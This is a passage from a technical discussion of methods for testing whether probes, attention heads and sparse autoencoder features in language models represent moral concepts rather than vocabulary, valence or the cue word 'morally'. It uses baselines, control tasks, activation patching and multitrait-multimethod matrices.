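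A second experiment further trained three copies of the model, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on texts by Darwin. Probe accuracy was 74 or 75 percent in all three, but the copy trained on statements tolerated the least noise, a difference that was only just significant after the correction. Tolerance for noise depends on how widely the classes are separated. Two families of words could be as widely separated as right and wrong, so we can't use this measure to determine whether a probe has found moral vocabulary or moral concepts.

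Reblitz-Richardson also describes three checks for the single-word probe: holding out keywords, testing on paraphrases, and testing on pairs in which a surface feature such as length no longer matches the label. Reblitz-Richardson did not run them, reasoning that the compositional transfer test is stricter than all three combined. But that test used different probes trained on different pairs. It shows that the model has information about conduct that carries over to new constructions, but not that a direction computed from "betrayed" and "greeted" captures this information.

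### Does the transfer result exclude valence?

A probe could separate "protect" from "humiliate" by valence alone. It could then separate "safe" from "hurt" in the same way, and so transfer well to new words without using any context. The word-count baseline would fail on the new words because it treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated entries.

Reblitz-Richardson published eight example pairs, two for each construction. In six of them, the sentence labelled moral has the more pleasant word or phrase:

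- "protect" rather than "humiliate"
- "welcome" rather than "unwelcome"
- "safe" rather than "hurt"
- "provide for" rather than "deprive"
- "innocent" rather than "guilty"
- "protect" rather than "expose"

In the seventh pair, the moral sentence has the less pleasant word, since giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is labelled moral and giving it to a "wealthy" one immoral. In the eighth, which contrasts a "shivering child" with a "bored heir", neither phrase is clearly more pleasant. Someone who always chose the sentence with the more pleasant words, and guessed on the eighth pair, would get 81 percent right on average. Eight pairs are far too few to estimate how well this rule would do on all 200, but the figure is close enough to the probe's 85 percent to make valence a serious explanation. "Protect" also appears in two constructions, so not all the words in the held-out constructions were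 new.

The two exceptions are both target pairs. If the other 48 target pairs are like these two, a probe that relied on pleasant words should do badly on them, but the lowest transfer score for any construction was 0.80. This would be good evidence against word valence if the score is an ordinary accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't specify whether the rule that gives credit for reversed labels also applied to the probe's transfer scores. If it did, a valence probe that labelled only 20 percent of the target sentences correctly would have scored 0.80.

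Even with ordinary scoring, the probe could be responding to how pleasant the whole event is. Giving bread to a hungry stranger is more heart-warming than giving it to a wealthy one, even though "hungry" is a less pleasant word than "wealthy". The transfer result therefore rules out memorised keywords but not general valence. Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral foundations also lists a non-moral valence control as missing.

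A better baseline would use the meanings of words without their context. One option is to average the model's fixed word vectors for each sentence and train a classifier on these averages, using the same splits as the probe. Another is to give the classifier only valence ratings for the words in each sentence. If either baseline transfers to new constructions as well as the probe does, the probe's transfer is not evidence that it uses context.

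To test whether the probe tracks the valence of whole events, the researcher can run the trained probe on non-moral pairs, such as Reblitz-Richardson's 210 sentiment pairs with any that have moral content removed. A probe that tracks only moral content should have near 50 percent accuracy on pairs like "excellent food" and "terrible food", while a valence probe should separate them.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe with two word-based baselines in a study of ten emotions, where guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. TF-IDF reached 54.6 percent and the model's initial token vectors reached 54.5 percent, while a probe at layer 11 reached 63.6 percent. The probe's advantage of about 9 points therefore came from information that neither baseline could use.

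The same study tried assigning each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation, which is similar to using a difference in means. This method reached only 52.1 percent, slightly below word counts. A researcher who plans to use a difference in means should test that direction itself, because it may fail even when a trained probe succeeds.

Sentence embeddings, single vectors that a separate model produces for whole texts, are another common baseline. They don't always outperform word-based baselines. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) classified questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty and got 62 percent with sentence embeddings, 73 percent with TF-IDF and 90 percent with a probe. Sentence embeddings are also harder to interpret as a baseline than fixed word vectors, because they reflect context and a probe that only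 matches them could still have learned more than vocabulary.

### Rules, consequences and rewritten questions

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested a moral probe on rewritten questions. Each training item described an action and asked whether it was acceptable, either in light of a social rule or "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The probe was trained to distinguish the two kinds of question using the model's activations at the last token. Shi then wrote 32 new items with different phrasing, half of them about legal matters.

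| Classifier | Original phrasing | Rewritten items |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| TF-IDF, with word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Probe at layer 10 | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Hand-made keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The perfect scores in the first column show only that the question templates were easy to recognise. On the rewritten items, accuracy from word counts fell to chance, and the probe did little better. The probe's accuracy of 0.594 is 19 correct answers out of 32, and guessing would do at least that well about 19 percent of the time.

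Shi reports that the probe beats the stronger word-based classifier by 0.156, but that is its lead over the classifier that uses word pairs, which did worse on these items than the one that uses single words. The probe's lead over the single-word classifier is 0.094, or three items. This is weak evidence that the probe learned anything beyond the templates, though the sample is too small to show that it didn't.

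For this distinction, the keyword detector, a short list of well-chosen words, was more reliable than the probe trained on 720 examples, because a question about rules still has to mention something like a rule. Shi acknowledges that some of these words remained in the rewritten items and doesn't claim that the probe is the best available classifier.

Shi also held out one source of scenarios at a time. Accuracy was between 0.90 and 1.00 for three sources but only 0.517 for the fourth, in which both kinds of question begin with "Given that" and an excuse. Shi reports an average of 0.967 without this source; including it would lower the average to 0.854. We would expect this failure from a probe that recognises how questions begin, although the two kinds of question still ended differently.

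Steering along the direction changed the model's judgments about as much as rewriting the question from one style to the other. A direction for the wording could have the same effect, so this doesn't establish what the direction represents. Shi cautiously interprets the results as sensitivity to the style of a moral question, not as evidence that the model reasons from rules or consequences.

### A larger test with misleading words

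In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) provide a non-moral comparison with more data and stronger baselines. They used probes to predict whether a request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right, so random guessing would be 12.5 percent accurate. They wrote scenarios in families of eight, with one request for each combination of answers, and kept each family in a single data split.

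They also built a set of 220 misleading requests. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is in the request. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without knowing the intended answers.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
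| TF-IDF, words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| TF-IDF, with character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes, range over four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

The probes beat the best baseline by 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests and by 20 to 24 points on misleading ones. The larger advantage on misleading requests is good evidence that the probes used information the baselines lacked. With 220 items, the result is also much less likely than Shi's to be due to chance.

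The probes still lost 30 to 34 points on the misleading requests, so they probably relied partly on the same cues as the baselines. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because the misleading requests were harder for reasons unrelated to their wording. Testing a version of each request without the misleading phrase would help separate these explanations. In a moral test, for example, each "fair weather" sentence could be paired with one that says "sunny weather".

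One of the three labels depends on wording by definition. Choo and colleagues count a request as changing the world only if it contains an explicit verb for doing so, such as "book". The word-count baseline was correct on 79 percent of the misleading requests aimed at this label, compared with 61 and 44 percent for the other two. A high baseline is acceptable here because the words are part of what the label means. The same may be true of a moral concept defined by its vocabulary, such as the use of slurs.

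### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog" might get label 12 wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising words. They defined

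selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was much better at memorising but barely more accurate on the real task, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control isn't comparable to the real task, because giving a word the same label everywhere removes the ambiguity of natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as on how flexible the probe is.

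If every test keyword in the moral pairs is new, no probe can predict the random label the control gives it, so control accuracy will be near 50 percent whatever the probe has learned. The control is more useful when keywords recur, because it then shows how easily the probe can memorise them.

A simpler version shuffles the labels of whole texts. In the emotion study, this reduced accuracy to 10.6 percent, about the same as guessing. Shuffling helps catch mistakes such as test data leaking into training, but a word-only classifier passes this check too. The classifier that reached 86 percent on the single-word moral pairs would fall to about 50 percent with shuffled labels, a selectivity of about 36 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference doesn't work here because it would also imply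 that word counts encode a moral concept.

### Interpreting combinations of results

When the probe and the word-only baseline both score high, the test can't show whether the probe uses more than vocabulary. This is true of the single-word moral pairs, where the probe scores 0.96 and the baseline 0.86. One way to find out is to test the probe on texts that the baseline can't separate.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares concept directions with a word-based baseline for mathematical concepts. The baseline, which grouped words that occur in similar texts, reached an AUROC of 0.98, while directions computed as differences in means reached only 0.72 to 0.79. Among texts with nearly equal word-based scores, the directions still reached 0.59 to 0.64, so they contained a little information that the baseline lacked.

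The weakness was in those directions, not in the models. Gangloff trained a probe on statements about whether an object belongs to a class, such as the abelian groups. On classes that were missing from the training data, the probe scored about 0.85 in one model and 0.98 in another. Word counts scored 0.20, so they mostly ranked the statements backwards. A direction that does no better than a word-based baseline is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

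A small margin with good transfer is more encouraging, because careful pairs lower the probe's accuracy as well as the baseline's. The compositional pairs, for example, have an average margin of 14 points at step 36,000 but strong transfer in the trained model. The strength of this evidence depends on whether fixed word vectors and valence scores fail the same transfer test. Until someone tests them, the result supports a general distinction between good and bad events, which may or may not be moral.

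If a probe succeeds at the first layer, that suggests vocabulary is enough for the task. Reblitz-Richardson used keyword pairs and could decode all six moral foundations at that layer. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity was easier to decode from the first layer. The first layer's output can already include some context, so the model's initial token vectors make a cleaner baseline. If a probe on a later layer clearly outperforms one on those vectors, as in the emotion study, the improvement is what needs explaining.

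A probe at a later layer may still be measuring vocabulary. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that particular words continued to influence representations in the middle layers, even where a linear probe had more trouble identifying the words. A researcher who picks a middle layer to avoid the influence of vocabulary still has to run the tests with unseen and misleading words at that layer.

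## Telling moral content from other norms and from the word "morally"

Tests with word-only baselines and unseen words can show that a probe uses more than vocabulary, but not that it detects morality rather than a general difference between good and bad. The same doubt applies to the components of a model that produce its moral answers. After the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may give "justified" more probability than "wrong". Researchers can find components that change this difference, but those components could be responding to the moral subject, the call for a judgment of someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

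Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance*, picked out the neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose activations differed most between contrasting prompts, and shifted the model's judgments by changing those neurons. Their control prompts were neutral, so the experiment couldn't show whether the same neurons also affect judgments about bad manners. Liga, Yu and Magnini built the missing controls in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. The three explanations make different predictions:

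| If a component responds to | Role in moral and other judgments | Effect of removing "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| moral content | larger in moral judgments | the difference remains |
| any judgment of conduct | equal | both roles remain |
| the word "morally" | equal | both roles disappear |

### The pairs and the answer score

Of the 227 pairs that passed the human ratings, 80 are moral, 107 are about other norms and 40 are descriptive, with no judgment of anyone's conduct. The average moral rating was 2.8 out of 3 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other-norm pairs.

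| Kind of pair | Better version / worse version |
|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
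| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same length. In the two main frames (the fixed text around a phrase), the prompt opens with two example sentences that describe a sunny day as good and a flat tire as bad. Then comes the phrase, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". In Llama-3.2-1B, the example sentences raised the probability of an evaluative word after a plain "is" from 2–16 percent to 31–63 percent.

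Liga and colleagues score an answer from the probabilities of the next word:

S = P(14 positive words) − P(14 negative words)

The positive words include "acceptable" and "good", and the negative words include "unacceptable" and "wrong". Suppose the positive words get 60 percent after "Comforting a crying child" and the negative words get 20 percent, so S is 0.4. If they get 30 and 50 percent after "Mocking a crying child", S is −0.2. The difference of 0.6 is the model's preference for the better version.

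The 14 models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each outcome before running any model on the new pairs.

### Activation patching

An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Activation patching can show which heads carry a preference. It involves running a model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those saved from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, we can run "The Colosseum is in" with some activations from "The Louvre is in". If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark.

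Liga and colleagues ran each model on the better version of a pair and saved the output of every head. They then ran it on the worse version, replacing one head's output with its saved output, and recorded the change in S. If S rises from −0.2 to −0.1, that head's effect on the pair is 0.1. They repeated this for every head and pair.

Patching can only find components that treat the two prompts differently. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts asking which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that represent that the answer is a country. Similarly, comforting and mocking a child are both moral matters, so a head that only marked the topic as moral would have the same output for both prompts and show no effect. The experiment therefore finds heads that help separate better from worse conduct,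 and tests whether they do so mainly for moral matters.

### Three errors that make heads look moral

Liga and colleagues chose ten heads per model using an older set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive controls. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, which would make almost the whole model look moral. But the effects of all heads together were also larger on moral pairs, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in six of the seven base models. Comparing raw effects mostly measures this overall difference. Liga and colleagues therefore divide each head's effect by the total for that pair:

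share of a head = |effect of that head| / (sum of |effects| of all heads)

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 on a moral pair and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 on an etiquette pair. Every raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but the heads account for 50, 25 and 25 percent of the total effect on both pairs, so no head is specifically moral.

Another error is to use controls in a different frame from the moral pairs. The older controls ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own answer words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average raw effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on these controls, but only 1.03 times the effect on other-norm pairs that ended in "is morally". The gap between the moral pairs and the older controls evidently has little to do with moral content. It could come from the frame, the answer words or the controls' descriptive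 content, all of which differed.

Testing components on the pairs used to select them also exaggerates their specificity, because some of the components were selected partly by luck. In a later experiment on sparse autoencoder features, Liga and colleagues selected features using half of the pairs, then removed those features and tested on the other half. The effect on moral judgments was about half as large as when they selected and tested on the same pairs.

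New pairs don't completely solve this problem. Any two sets of pairs divide the effects among heads somewhat differently, so heads chosen on moral pairs may have a slightly larger share of the effect on other moral pairs for that reason alone. Liga and colleagues checked this by also choosing heads on other-norm pairs, and found that neither set of heads clearly specialised in its own kind of pair. With "morally" in the prompt, the share for heads chosen on moral pairs was 1.04 times as large on new moral pairs as on other-norm pairs. For heads chosen on other-norm pairs, the corresponding ratio in favour of other-norm pairs was 1.01.

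A researcher building a concept direction can make the same errors. For instance, they might try every layer and report the highest accuracy as the result. They need to choose the layer using one set of pairs and measure the accuracy they report on another.

### What the heads respond to

On the new pairs, the ten heads had nearly the same share for moral judgments as for judgments by other norms. Liga and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on these heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages over all prompts and measuring how much of the preference disappeared.

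| Measure | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs ÷ share on other-norm pairs (97.5% interval) | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
| Preference lost on moral pairs, median | 23% | 18% |
| Preference lost on other-norm pairs, median | 28% | 21% |

Both intervals lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range that Liga and colleagues had set in advance as too small a difference to matter. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by about 1 percent. In 10 of the 14 models, removing the selected heads had a larger effect on moral pairs than removing any of 20 random sets.

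The ratio of 0.90, which might suggest that the heads slightly favour other norms, depends on the scoring method. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the same push toward a word can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point. When Liga and colleagues used log-odds, which avoid much of this problem, the ratios were 1.02 with "morally" and 0.98 without it. The heads aren't specific to morality under either score.

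Removing the example sentences and leaving only the phrase and "is morally" raised the ratio to 1.12. Replacing "morally" with "socially" gave 1.08, so most of this small lean toward moral pairs doesn't require a moral word.

The heads don't just detect the word "morally" either. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, such as training a dog to shake hands or smothering a baby, removing the heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads. This shows that the heads work on text written by other researchers, but not whether they are specific to morality, because all of the scenarios call for moral judgment.

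Even "judgment of conduct" may be too narrow. The heads' share of the effect was about a fifth larger on other-norm pairs than on descriptive pairs about things. Liga and colleagues also tested 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on other-norm pairs (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92–1.09), although winning a raffle isn't conduct that anyone judges. With "morally", about half of the difference remained. The heads are therefore best described as part of a general system for evaluation, with a somewhat larger role when the phrase is about a person.

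Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show another weakness of patching one head at a time in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*: it generally can't establish whether a head's effect stays the same once another head changes. They tested this directly for two connected heads in GPT-2 small, on a task about names. Changing the upstream head altered the other's effect by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size. That is reassuring for those heads, but nobody has run the same test on the moral ones. The removal results are less vulnerable to this problem, because Liga and colleagues removed all ten heads together instead of adding up their separate effects.

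### Exchanging "morally" and "typically"

Researchers often name a sparse autoencoder's learned components, called features, after the texts that give them high weights. Liga and colleagues used 14 autoencoders, covering seven of the models, and found 37 to 222 features in each that separated moral from neutral prompts. The number of features that separated moral prompts from prompts about other norms was 3.9 to 18.4 times smaller.

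It would be easy to conclude that most of the features encode norms in general. But the moral and other-norm prompts all ended in "morally", while most of the neutral prompts ended in "typically". Liga and colleagues therefore exchanged the final words for 91 features from layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the features' average activation:

| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or a similar word |
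|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

These are the four cells of a crossed design, so we can separate the effect of the word from the effect of the content as before:

word effect = [(0.150 − 0.007) + (0.096 − 0.001)] / 2 ≈ 0.119

content effect = [(0.150 − 0.096) + (0.007 − 0.001)] / 2 = 0.030

The final word had about four times the effect of the content. The content made a difference of 0.054 with "morally" but only 0.006 without it, so these features would be almost useless for finding moral content in ordinary text.

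That test used one autoencoder and the same pairs used to select the features, but the pattern held on the new pairs in all 14 autoencoders. When the phrases ended in "morally", activation on descriptive phrases was 70 to 99 percent of that on moral phrases. Without the word, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its level with "morally". Other final words had intermediate effects. In the ten autoencoders at layer 7 or deeper, the median activation on moral phrases was 79 percent of its "morally" level with "ethically", 50 percent with "socially" and 31 percent with "logically".

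The choice of comparison texts made a large difference. Liga and colleagues also selected features that separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms with the same ending. In 11 of the 14 autoencoders, these features were only 9 to 40 percent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral phrases. They followed the content much more closely, although removing them had no measurable effect on the models' judgments in 13 autoencoders. Negative examples about manners or prudence should likewise be more useful for building a concept direction than sentences about the weather.

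Features for other concepts can depend on cue words in the same way. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that separated step-by-step reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. These counts tend to be high because Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. But the features that the inserted tokens did not activate failed other tests, such as one in which the reasoning was reworded without changing its meaning.

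Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct activations with few features, and a common way to enforce this is to add a penalty for the size of each weight z:

(x − z)² + λ|z|

Here x is the true amount of a feature in the activation. The best weight is x minus λ/2, or zero if x is less than λ/2. Suppose λ/2 is 0.6 and a cue word always moves the activation by 3 in one direction. Its weight is then 2.4. If varied content also moves the activation by 3 in total, but evenly over 36 perpendicular directions, it contributes only 0.5 to each. This is below 0.6, so all 36 weights are zero and the description omits the content.

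This model is much simpler than a trained autoencoder, but it fits the moral case well because "morally" is the same word every time, while descriptions of different wrongs share little wording. A difference in means has no such penalty, but it can favour a cue word for a related reason, since averaging preserves whatever recurs in every example.

### Do the models represent which norm applies?

The models can usually tell standards such as morality and manners apart, even though the heads play an equal role in all kinds of judgment. Liga and colleagues gave the models five example sentences, followed by a prompt ending in "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for five standards, including "morality", "safety" and "manners". The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20 percent for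 guessing.

This information is present even when the prompt doesn't end with a moral cue. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues applied a Jacobian lens, which uses an intermediate activation to estimate which words the model is about to make probable. After a plain "is", the estimated probability of a few moral words, such as "morality" and "ethics", separated moral phrases from other-norm phrases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer. A measure defined by words can therefore track moral content, at least on these pairs.

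The lens also yields a direction that raises the moral words relative to the words for other standards. Removing this direction lowered the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models, and lowered other preferences less or not at all. Liga and colleagues built the direction from vocabulary instead of from their pairs, so the effect can't come from selecting and testing on the same data. The effect is small, which suggests that the models represent which standard applies but hardly use this in their verdicts. When the prompt included "morally", the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

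A linear probe alone could have misled readers into thinking that the selected heads specialise in telling moral matters from others. From the heads' combined output without "morally", the probe identified the right standard with a median accuracy of 83 percent, but ten random heads gave the same result. The selected heads also played a similar role in judgments of every kind.

Liga and colleagues also computed directions as differences in means, including one from unacceptable to acceptable versions. When they computed it separately from moral pairs and from other-norm pairs, the two results had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 at three quarters of the model's depth. Adding the combined direction made evaluations more positive for moral, other-norm and descriptive pairs alike. The choice of contrast matters because a researcher who had used only moral pairs might have called this a morality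 direction, although it works as a direction for good and bad.

The other direction ran from other-norm phrases to moral ones. Adding it after "is a matter of" raised the probability of the moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points, while adding it after a plain "is" made evaluations of every kind of phrase more negative. The direction evidently contained information about the topic and some of the negative tone of moral matters.

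A component can also look moral because of the situations that moral pairs describe. Liga and colleagues found that removing a few hundred neurons in four Llama models lowered preferences on moral pairs by 5 to 9 percent and hardly affected the other pairs. They then repeated the test on matched phrases like the seatbelt examples quoted earlier. In Llama-3.2-1B, the preference fell by 5.9 percent on the moral phrases and 5.4 percent on the prudential ones. The neurons seem to respond mostly to the kind of situation, regardless of who would be harmed.

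### Passing the cue-word test but not the specificity test

Whether a component is specific to morality is a separate question from whether it merely detects a moral word. The heads keep working without "morally", but they work just as well for manners and evidence. Features selected against neutral prompts mostly depend on the word and hardly respond to anything without it. Calling both the heads and these features "not moral" would hide the fact that the heads help produce real moral judgments.

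Passing the cue-word test doesn't rule out every lexical explanation. The heads receive information from the words that differ within a pair, so they could be responding to valence, as "mocking" is more negative than "comforting". Choosing the more pleasant word would give the wrong answer for some pairs, since "trusting" a surprising statistic is the worse version. But Liga and colleagues didn't compare the heads with a baseline that uses only each word's valence, so we don't know how much of the heads' role valence could explain.

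The result also depends partly on measuring judgments through evaluative words. When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", they picked the better version for a median of 90 percent of the pairs. Removing the heads still reduced this preference, but the reduction was larger than for every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for other norms. Choosing between options may also rely on other components.

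The evidence about features is weaker than the evidence about heads, because the autoencoders capture little of what changes within a pair. If d is the true difference between the two activations and d̂ is the difference between their reconstructions, the standard measure is

R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting no difference scores 0. With "morally" in the prompt, the average score was below 0 in 13 of the 14 autoencoders. Without it, the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. The models could have moral features that these autoencoders miss, so not finding them is weak evidence that they don't exist.

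The prompts were short English phrases, and even the instruction-trained models received them as plain text without the usual chat format. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems probably have. The agreement across three model families makes a shared system for evaluation plausible in similar models. But larger models could have more specialised components, and a conversation about a moral dilemma could involve processes that completing a single phrase doesn't.

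## Checking a direction against human labels and related concepts

A direction can respond to more than vocabulary, and more to morality than to manners, and still not measure the concept it is named for. A fairness direction should also agree more with other measures of fairness than with measures of loyalty. Campbell and Fiske checked for this with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which also works for directions. It is a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

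### A matrix for directions

To build the table, we choose at least two concepts and at least two kinds of material, such as single-word pairs and the Moral Foundations Vignettes. We compute a direction for each combination at the same layer and fill the table with the cosine similarities between directions. In this invented example, each diagonal entry is the cosine similarity between two directions for the same concept, computed from separate samples of the same material.

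| | Fairness, pairs | Loyalty, pairs | Fairness, vignettes | Loyalty, vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, pairs | 0.90 | | | |
| Loyalty, pairs | 0.55 | 0.90 | | |
| Fairness, vignettes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Loyalty, vignettes | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The two fairness directions, which were built from different materials, have a cosine of 0.30, and the two loyalty directions have a cosine of 0.35. Pairing a fairness direction with a loyalty direction from the other material gives lower cosines (0.20 and 0.15), so the directions contain something specific to each concept. But fairness and loyalty directions from the same material have cosines of 0.55 and 0.60, so a direction depends more on the material than on the concept.

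We can estimate by how much. Suppose each direction has length 1 and consists of perpendicular parts: one common to all four directions, one for the concept, one for the material and a remainder. The cosine between two directions is then the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they share. Averaging the entries of each type gives

common + concept = 0.325

common + material = 0.575

common = 0.175

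The concept accounts for 0.15 of the squared length and the material for 0.40. A researcher with only the single-word pairs would see 0.90 within a concept and 0.55 between concepts, and might attribute the whole difference of 0.35 to the concepts. Of that difference, 0.15 carries over to the vignettes. The other 0.20 is specific to one concept in one material, and the keywords are an obvious possible source.

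Cosines between directions can mislead if activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. A second matrix, containing correlations between the directions' scores on the same texts, is therefore useful. It can also include human ratings and dictionary scores as further methods.

### How many pairs a stable direction takes

Noise limits how well two directions can agree. If r₁ and r₂ are the diagonal entries for two directions, we expect

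observed cosine = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

The observed cosine is 85 percent of the true one when the diagonal entries are 0.90 and 0.80. If the entries were 0.5 and 0.2, a true cosine of 0.95 would appear as 0.30, and we could learn almost nothing about the concept from low agreement between materials.

To measure stability, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs 200 times for each moral foundation. Each time, Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs with replacement from the original 32, trained a new probe on them and computed its cosine with the original probe. The average cosines were 0.74 to 0.83 in the first six layers of OLMo-2 1B and 0.79 to 0.85 in the other ten. Reblitz-Richardson counts a direction as stable above 0.8.

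That threshold is more lenient than it looks, because the resampled pairs all come from the original 32 and share their noise. Let S be the squared length of the part that any sample would produce, and V the squared length of the noise in a difference in means from 32 pairs. Resampling adds about as much noise again, so the cosine b between a resampled direction and the original satisfies

b² = (S + V) / (S + 2V)

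Directions from two separate samples would have a cosine of r = S / (S + V). Combining the two formulas gives

r = 2 − 1/b²

A pure-noise direction would have an r of 0 but a b of 0.71. A b of 0.80 corresponds to an r of 0.44, and a b of 0.82, which is typical of the later layers, corresponds to an r of 0.51. These are rough estimates because trained probes aren't simple averages, but they suggest that a new set of 32 pairs would give a noticeably different direction.

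We can roughly estimate the sample size needed from the earlier formula for vectors from N stories, which simplifies to N / (N + k), where k is the ratio of noise to signal in a single example. An r of 0.51 with 32 pairs implies a k of about 30, so an r of 0.8 would take about 120 pairs and 0.9 about 270. For the story-based vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues, an r of 0.9 would take 80 to 110 stories per side. A researcher can check stability directly by splitting the pairs into two halves that share no keywords and comparing the directions built from each. Individual words can't explain agreement between the halves, though a family of similar words still can.

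### What the six moral directions share

Reblitz-Richardson compared the six moral directions not only with the non-moral set described earlier but also with a second one, in which all the concepts share the same neutral sentences:

| Six directions | Neutral sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | matched to each concept | 0.013 |
| Moral | matched to each foundation | 0.26 |
| Non-moral | one shared set of 40 | 0.53 |

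The last row shows how much the negative examples matter. When all six concepts share the same neutral sentences, anything unusual about those sentences affects every direction. The moral directions don't have this problem because each foundation has its own neutral sentences. Their similarity must therefore come from the moral sentences or from how these differ from the neutral sentences they are paired with.

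The first row is a weak control. Its six concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little in common, so we would expect an average cosine near zero, whereas the moral foundations all concern how people behave, often in emotional terms. A closer comparison would use six kinds of non-moral misfortune, such as illness, storms and lost luggage. If those directions also had an average cosine near 0.26, the similarity between the moral directions would probably come from unpleasantness.

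The study has no control for emotional charge, but we can calculate how much of it would be needed to explain the result. If six directions have an average cosine of c with one another, and each has a cosine of v with an emotion direction, removing that direction leaves

(c − v²) / (1 − v²)

With c = 0.26 and v = 0.5, this is 0.013, the same as for the non-moral concepts, so a moderate overlap with emotional charge would be enough. The directions also come from the 240 single-word pairs, on which a classifier given only words reaches 86 percent accuracy. Shared connotations of the keywords therefore remain a plausible explanation.

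Noise also makes it harder to tell whether the six directions are distinct. Reblitz-Richardson would treat an average cosine above 0.95 as evidence of a single general moral direction. But if directions built from separate samples for the same foundation have a cosine of only about 0.5, six noisy copies of a single direction would also average about 0.5. The observed average of 0.26 is lower, which suggests that the foundations differ somewhat, but the gap is much smaller than the 0.95 threshold implies. The six directions span five dimensions after centring, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that six random directions would too.

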